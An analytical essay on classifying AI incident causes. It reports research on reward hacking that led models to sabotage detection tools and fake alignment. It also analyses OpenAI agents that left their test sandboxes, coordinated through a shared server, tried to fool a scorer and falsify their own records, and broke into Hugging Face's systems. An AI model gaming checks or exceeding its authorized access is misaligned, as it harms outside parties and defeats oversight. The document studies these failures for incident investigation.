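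The same selection affects detection times. Of the incidents, 51% were silent, and people took an average of 4.2 days to notice them, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Silent failures that nobody noticed couldn't enter the sample, so the true share and delay are probably both higher.

A documented cause can also be wrong. In one of Paul and Nandy's examples, passing a number between Python and TypeScript programs supposedly changed it from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which made an equality test fail and lost 23% of the results. Those are the same number in the standard number format of both languages, so the explanation can't be right as written. The results may well have been lost, but the recorded cause would not help anyone find out why.

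### When a faulty task teaches the wrong objective

Unlike the faults in Claude's servers and Grok's prompt, a fault in training changes the model's weights, and it can do so without any visible sign. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a popular open-source library for training language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), the code should have used the ratio between the probabilities that the model and a reference copy assigned to it. With one setting, it used the average ratio for the whole answer instead, so ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would average to 1 and hide both differences. The usual measures of training looked healthy, and a contributor found the error only by checking the code against a published specification. It is unknown how many models people trained with the bug or how it affected them.

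A flawed reward taught ChatGPT to talk about goblins. OpenAI had rewarded playful language for an optional "Nerdy" personality, without realizing that the reward favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks later training spread it by reusing the model's own outputs. This did little harm, but OpenAI had rewarded something it didn't want, and the model had learned to do it in contexts where it wasn't rewarded.

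The same process can have much worse results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, another term for specification gaming. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks they knew it could exploit, taken from Anthropic's own model training. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any tests ran.

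The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for a tool meant to detect reward hacking. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed that it was faking good behaviour to hide its aims. It also cooperated with malicious requests. The researchers had supplied the cheating methods and picked exploitable tasks, so the results show that training on faulty tasks can cause this behaviour, but they don't measure how often ordinary training does.

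Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and added a control. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that cheating was the reliable way to pass. In a second version, they closed the loopholes. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not when it trained on the repaired version. This is close to a rechallenge, because the same model was trained by the same method with and without the fault.

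The effect doesn't appear in every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with other open models. Their paper, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports that these models reliably learned to cheat but became more broadly misaligned only in some runs and on some tests.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. Inoculation cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break other rules only if the cheating itself is against the rules. Inoculation also worked for Jose and Stastny. Golechha's team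 saw no measurable benefit, but they consider their result hard to interpret because their models so rarely misbehaved on most tests.

Presenting reward hacking to the model as helpful before it learned to cheat did not reduce its misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

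### Why repairing the task does not undo the lesson

Once engineers know that a task rewards cheating, they can fix its tests in an afternoon. The model keeps the weights it learned from the broken version. In the training method that Jose and Stastny used, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the training strengthens those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ spread of rewards in the group

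Suppose two of a model's four attempts at a task cheat and pass, and two honest ones fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training strengthens cheating. If engineers repair the task only after the model has come to cheat every time, all four new attempts fail. Every reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the repaired task. If one attempt happens to be honest and correct, training will strengthen honest programming. That may stop the cheating, but it doesn't directly correct what the model learned to do elsewhere, such as sabotaging a safety tool.

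Further training can also hide the problem. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern in models trained to write insecure code, another kind of bad training data that leads to wider misbehaviour. After further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, the models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers again when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

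Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions in the code format and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without that format, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even in mixes with far more insecure code. Inoculation prompting also left hidden triggers, although fewer when the training examples came from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues note that all these measures still reduce misbehaviour overall, so developers have reason to use them. But an investigator who checks a repaired model only with ordinary questions could easily conclude wrongly that it is fixed, so the check needs to include prompts that resemble the faulty task.

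The surest repair is to return to weights saved before the fault and train again without it. OpenAI did roughly this when it rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier model. This repair becomes expensive when the next model is already in training. OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it needed the extra instruction.

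### Recording where a fault entered and what it produced

The label "implementation bug" identifies where a fault lies, while "misaligned objective" and "capability failure" describe how the system behaves. A broken training task can therefore be a bug that produces a misaligned objective, and a database that allows only one of these labels omits part of the explanation. Two separate fields would record whether the fault entered in training or in operation and what it produced.

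| Case | Where the fault entered | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's three server faults, 2025 | Operation | Capability failure |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026 | Operation | Capability failure |
| Grok, May 2025 | Operation, through a deliberate change | Misaligned objective while the instruction was in place |
| Grok, July 2025 | Operation, perhaps with a contribution from training | Misaligned objective while the instructions were in place |
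| TRL bug | Training | Unknown |
| OpenAI's goblins | Training | Misaligned objective, in a mild form |
| Exploitable programming tasks | Training | Misaligned objective |
| Clinic's software sends the dose twice | Operation | Wrong output from a model that did its task correctly |

For the server faults, "capability failure" has to refer to the whole system, because the weights were as good as before but the product had become less reliable. The clinic's case needs its own value, because the assistant correctly added up the figures it received.

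The field recording where a fault entered shows whether engineers can repair the system without changing the model's weights. The fault's effect matters more for the immediate response, because a system that has learned to sabotage safety tools needs closer supervision than one that has become forgetful, regardless of where the fault entered.

The July Grok episode doesn't fit a single entry point, and the May episode is hard to call a fault because somebody made that change on purpose. A fault can also move from operation into training. Suppose a bug in the clinic's software records rejected drafts as approved, and the vendor later trains the assistant on those records. The training would reward the assistant for writing doses that nurses had refused, and correcting the log afterwards wouldn't stop it from writing them.

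## Where do cause categories break down, and what could replace a single label?

Recording where a fault entered and what it produced still assumes that an incident has one fault. Many incidents have several, and an investigator who knows all of them has to decide which to record.

### When every cause was necessary

Suppose the clinic's software sends the morning dose twice, and the clinic has not switched on the dose limit that would have caught the error. Together, these harm 100 patients over a year. Either fixing the software or switching on the limit would have prevented all 100 injuries, so each factor accounts for 100% of the harm and the two shares add up to 200%. A database that allows one cause per incident might file all 100 under "implementation bug", and a reader could easily conclude that dose limits don't matter.

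Hospitals have the same problem with root cause analysis, their usual method for investigating serious incidents. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the first problem is the name, which implies a single cause. Investigations then tend to describe a simple chain of events, when several conditions may have acted together. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on mental health services, reports that critics have raised this objection for years without displacing the method. It also cites evidence that investigators in these services rarely find a root cause.

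Reviewers could replace the single label with a list of every contributing factor, then count how many incidents each factor appears in. The percentages can add up to more than 100% because one incident can have several factors. The list could go on indefinitely, so it needs a limit. For example, the patient's fall might not have happened without the vomiting, and it would not have happened if the clinic had been closed that day. A workable rule is to include a factor only if somebody could have changed it and the change would make similar harm less likely.

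### Where to stop asking why

One popular form of root cause analysis, the "5 whys", has investigators ask why an event happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote it, but Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, points out that its popularity doesn't come from any evidence that it works. For the clinic, the answers might be:

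1. The patient fainted because the dose was too high.
2. The dose was too high because the assistant doubled it and a nurse approved it.
3. The nurse approved it because there were 200 other drafts to check that morning.
4. There were so many drafts because the clinic had cut staff when it bought the assistant.
5. The clinic had cut staff because the vendor advertised the assistant as a way to save time.

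The clinic may send the nurse on a course if it stops at the third answer, or complain to the vendor if it stops at the fifth. The second answer also contains two causes, but the clinic follows up only the one involving the nurse, so nobody asks why the assistant doubled the dose.

Peerally and colleagues describe a real case in which the investigation ended too early. A surgeon at a large hospital put the wrong lens in a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

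Investigators have several reasons to stop early. When Peerally and colleagues were writing, hospitals had 60 days to complete an analysis in the UK and 45 in the United States. A team may also settle on what these researchers call "a cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out anything the hospital can't fix or would prefer not to discuss. If the hospital has no control over the maker of a confusing machine, it may end up taking responsibility for a problem it can't solve.

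Investigators have to stop tracing causes somewhere, so a record should state where they stopped and why. They may have run out of time, lacked access to the vendor's logs, or reached something nobody could change. In the first two cases, a later investigator could trace the causes further.

### Looking at several levels at once

Aviation has a scheme that makes it harder to stop at the person nearest the accident. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation, divides contributing factors into four levels. Investigators can code factors at every level where they find evidence. Applied to the clinic, the levels might look like this:

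| HFACS level | Possible entry for the doubled prescription |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The nurse approved the draft without checking it |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The nurse was tired, and the screen gave unusual doses no emphasis |
| Unsafe supervision | A manager assigned more drafts than one person could check |
| Organizational influences | The clinic cut staff and left the dose limit off |

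The developers of HFACS reported good agreement between trained raters. Some later tests by other researchers found much less, especially when raters had to choose a specific category rather than just a level. The scheme also centres on the people who operate a machine and the organization they work for, so it has no natural category for what an AI developer rewarded in training.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains accidents as failures of the controls meant to keep a system within safe limits, rather than as chains of events. Investigators using her approach map who or what controls each part of the system. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it received, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

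The nurse at the clinic could approve or reject the assistant's drafts but had no indication of which ones were unusual. If the vendor measured quality by counting approvals, its results would look best when nurses checked the drafts least. Neither problem is a broken part or a single mistake, so a search for a faulty component could miss both. However, this kind of analysis produces an explanation specific to one incident, which is hard to compare with many others.

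### Hindsight, old categories and lawyers

Hindsight can distort any of these methods. Suppose a monitoring tool raises 200 alerts in a month and one of them is serious. Staff who dismiss all 200 will be right 199 times, but an investigator who reads only the serious alert may find it inexcusable that they dismissed it. Investigators can limit this bias by recording what staff knew at the time and how often similar alerts had been false alarms. These records may show that the problem lay more with the tool than with the staff.

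Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that classified incidents by AI method and was designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Adding categories would fix this, but the new figures wouldn't be comparable with those from earlier years unless somebody relabelled the old incidents. That is possible only if the database has kept a description of what happened and the evidence for it, because the label "other" doesn't show which new category an incident belongs in.

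Liability affects labels because the people who choose them may be sued or disciplined. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigation reports can reflect hierarchy and partisan interests instead of what investigators actually discussed. They don't think a promise of "no blame" solves this, because staff can see that courts and professional regulators still punish people, and because some conduct deserves punishment. They want a clear division between bodies that investigate in order to learn and bodies that hold people responsible. A database can't create that division, but it can record who made each entry and what they stood to lose from it.

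### A review designed for clinical AI

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to review individual AI failures. The name comes from morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons review cases that went badly to learn from them. Reviewers fill in four linked fields: the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the clinical pathway (how it affected care) and the corrective action.

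One of the five illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. A new patient asks for a refill. Her pill bottle says "daily", but her records give no schedule. The AI recommends refilling the daily dose.

| Field | Entry for the methotrexate case, shortened |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete medication history and a bottle that says "daily" |
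| Mechanism | The AI deferred to a wrong source and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | Unsafe recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it |
| Corrective action | Automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, and pharmacist review of risky refills |

Including the remedy is an improvement because a later reviewer can check whether anyone carried it out and whether it worked. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45% to 70% of the actions their investigations recommend. Mui and colleagues also treat missing information as a finding. If nobody can recover the logs or identify the model's version, reviewers record that as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness for the hospital to fix.

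Two clinicians classified the five cases and agreed on all 20 entries. This is weak evidence of reliability because the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the sample is tiny. Two people who agree only 86% of the time would still agree on 20 independent entries in a row about one time in 20. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme still needs testing across reviewers, hospitals and AI tools.

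The mechanism field also doesn't identify which of the three AI causes was responsible. An assistant might defer to the pill bottle because it lacks the knowledge that daily methotrexate is dangerous (a capability failure) or because training rewarded it for agreeing with what it was told (a misaligned objective). An automatic check would protect this patient in either case, but an assistant that had learned to agree would still accept other false statements.

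### A record with several parts

The useful parts of these methods fit together in a record with six elements:

- what people observed, in words that don't assume a cause
- contributing factors, sorted by level
- a grade of certainty for each factor
- the evidence behind each grade, and who supplied it
- "not established" as a valid entry
- a dated history of revisions

The separate field for observations follows the regulators' codes for medical devices, and the grades resemble those that drug assessors use. The grade needs two parts because a factor can be present without having contributed. For example, investigators might be able to prove from logs that the clinic had switched off the dose limit, but not know whether the limit would have caught this dose.

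The factor's contribution could count as "established" if a direct record or a controlled test shows that the incident depended on the factor. It would be "probable" if the evidence favours a contribution over other explanations, "possible" if other explanations fit about equally well, and "not established" if the evidence is too weak to support even "possible".

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

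The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of such a record because Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team have all published accounts of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, or flag. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

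The sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By late May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, and a team inside OpenAI had seen signs of both the notes and the internet access.

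On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Heavy use by the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access. It blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July.

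The next day, agents stuck on their tasks started a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

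Within hours, these agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. They could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include, and many hoped to find clues about it in Hugging Face's systems.

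On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Agents used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, and they downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the breach until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring.

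The AI Incident Database lists the breach as incident 1604. Its "implicated AI systems" include the research model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitGym and Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The list doesn't show which system acted, which was the test and which was breached.

### Filling in the record

The observation field could read: "During an OpenAI evaluation, AI agents left their test environment and gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems." The grades below come from applying the rules above to the published evidence.

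| Level | Factor | Present? | Contributed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents continued after recognizing that the attack was out of bounds | Established for some agents | Probable | Their written reasoning (METR) |
| Model | Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method | Established | Probable | Messages and reasoning (METR) |
| Model | Agents treated other agents' messages as permission | Established for some agents | Possible | Messages and reasoning (OpenAI) |
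| Training | Rewards reinforced cheating and probing of infrastructure | Established | Possible | Both increased during training (OpenAI) |
| Test | Many tasks had no known solution | Established | Probable | These tasks dominated the message board (OpenAI) |
| Test | Safeguards used in OpenAI's products were absent | Established | Probable | Later test with those safeguards (OpenAI) |
| Infrastructure | The shared package server had unknown flaws | Established | Established | Reconstruction of the agents' route (OpenAI) |
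| Organization | Software that reads models' reasoning was not monitoring these tests | Established | Possible | Later trial of the monitoring software (OpenAI) |
| Organization | Staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June | Established | Possible | Incident timeline (OpenAI) |
| Organization | The reason for that decision | Not established | Not established | OpenAI's review was still open in August |
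| Outside parties | Users had exposed credentials, and Hugging Face's software had unknown flaws | Established | Established | Reconstruction of the agents' route (OpenAI) |

The strongest evidence for a misaligned objective is that agents kept going after writing that they had no permission. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case of an agent concluding that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful tests of this. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they tried to hide from people.

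However, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others, so the agents weren't simply maximizing their own scores. A few refused to take part in the attack. One wrote that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical". The objective that best fits most of the evidence is to get tasks marked as passed, including other agents' tasks, by any available route, though the same model did not pursue this objective in every run.

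METR's evidence is limited because it scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although that model had taken part in the breach. METR says the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception.

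Two entries suggest a capability failure. The agents were wrong about the scorer, and some misjudged who could authorize them. One agent hesitated because it saw that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead. Better judgement might have shortened the attack or reduced the number of agents involved. But lack of ability is a poor explanation for the attack as a whole, which required great technical skill and continued after agents had identified the problem with it.

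The flaws in the package server are the clearest implementation bugs. They explain how the agents got out, but not why they wanted to.

### What the test contributed

Another fault lay in the tasks. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one of the other 700. Part of this difference is to be expected, because agents with solvable tasks needed less help. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the intended way. That exceeds the 22% of tasks no model had solved, perhaps because an agent can sometimes obtain the right flag by cheating.

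An impossible task explains why an agent got stuck, but not why it then broke the rules. OpenAI's plans address both problems. It is trying to find and repair such tasks, and it is training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

The missing safeguards matter more. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Agents had written that the attack was out of scope, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the original behaviour. The product's instructions probably made the model give more weight to a limit it already recognized. This test also changed several things at once, and OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. If OpenAI tested a different model, the result may not apply to the research model behind most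 of the breach, which the company has since locked away.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. For its review, OpenAI tuned its monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred, so the claim doesn't show what the software available in early July would have caught. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff had received one on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

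### Who wrote the entries, and when

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That describes the breach fairly, but the underlying behaviour looks less rare in the report's own timeline. Agents had been leaving notes for each other and finding ways onto the internet since May, during training, and some had already used Hugging Face credentials they found online.

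OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people see the incident. It brought in outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which can help keep the experts' work confidential. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the technical report for quoting almost no reasoning from the models or from OpenAI's employees. METR's report includes much of the models' reasoning, though OpenAI could redact the report. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It discloses that its drafting was influenced by how the report might affect developers' willingness to invite outside investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

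The dates of entries matter too. An entry written on 16 July would have listed the agents' operator as "not established". On 29 July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were not explicitly hacking and might not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An annotator who relied on that article might have chosen "capability failure". METR's report of 26 August made that label much harder to defend.

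### What the investigations left open

The largest gap is in how the behaviour arose. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and it says that rewarding them "may have contributed". Testing this would require training a similar model on repaired tasks and checking whether the behaviour still appeared, as Jose and Stastny did on a smaller scale. METR had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate the origins of the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

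A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and nobody has explained why. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs. If so, the attack may have faded partly by luck, and the damage it did is a poor guide to how much it could have done.

METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the only public account of this comes from OpenAI.

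The two investigations also differ over the agents' motives. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It did not check these classifications in detail. The agents were trying to cheat in both cases, so the misaligned objective remains the best explanation. But the remedy depends on the motive, because hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop an agent that wants to learn about the scorer.

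### What a longer record costs

A record like this takes far more work than a label. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and still called their investigation brief. Experts can apply the GMF labels to a news report in a few minutes. Most incidents will never be worth that much effort to investigate, and most public reports lack the evidence to fill in more than a few rows.

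Counting also becomes harder. If one team records "missing safeguards" as a single factor and another lists instructions, filters and monitors separately, the second team will appear to have found three times as many causes. Analysts can reduce this problem by counting incidents with at least one factor at a given level, instead of counting factors.

More entries also create more room for disagreement. The ten factors in the table, leaving out the row for an unknown reason, require 20 grades. If two assessors agreed on each grade 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would produce identical tables in only 12% of cases. But a later investigator could see each disagreement and which evidence might settle it. When two people give an incident different single labels, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or only about which cause matters most.

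There is still a good case for a few coarse labels. Peerally and colleagues argue that hospitals should analyse incidents together as well as one at a time, because a badly designed product may become obvious only when incidents from many organizations are compared. Analysing incidents together requires labels that people can apply quickly and consistently for years. Broad labels should also outlast a list of specific AI methods as the technology changes.

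The labels needn't be mutually exclusive. For every incident, a database could record "yes", "no" or "not established" for whether a misaligned objective, a capability failure and an implementation bug each contributed. For the Hugging Face breach, the answer would be "yes" for a misaligned objective and an implementation bug, and probably "yes" for a capability failure too, because of the mistake about the scorer. A single label would have left out two of those answers. Sidhu and colleagues note that a repository can use several taxonomies because they answer different questions, so a database can use these labels alongside labels for harm.

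Investigators could then reserve the full record for the most serious incidents and a random sample of the rest. They could also use the sample to check the quick labels. If full records showed that a third of the sampled incidents labelled only as capability failures also involved a bug, analysts would know roughly how far to adjust the totals.
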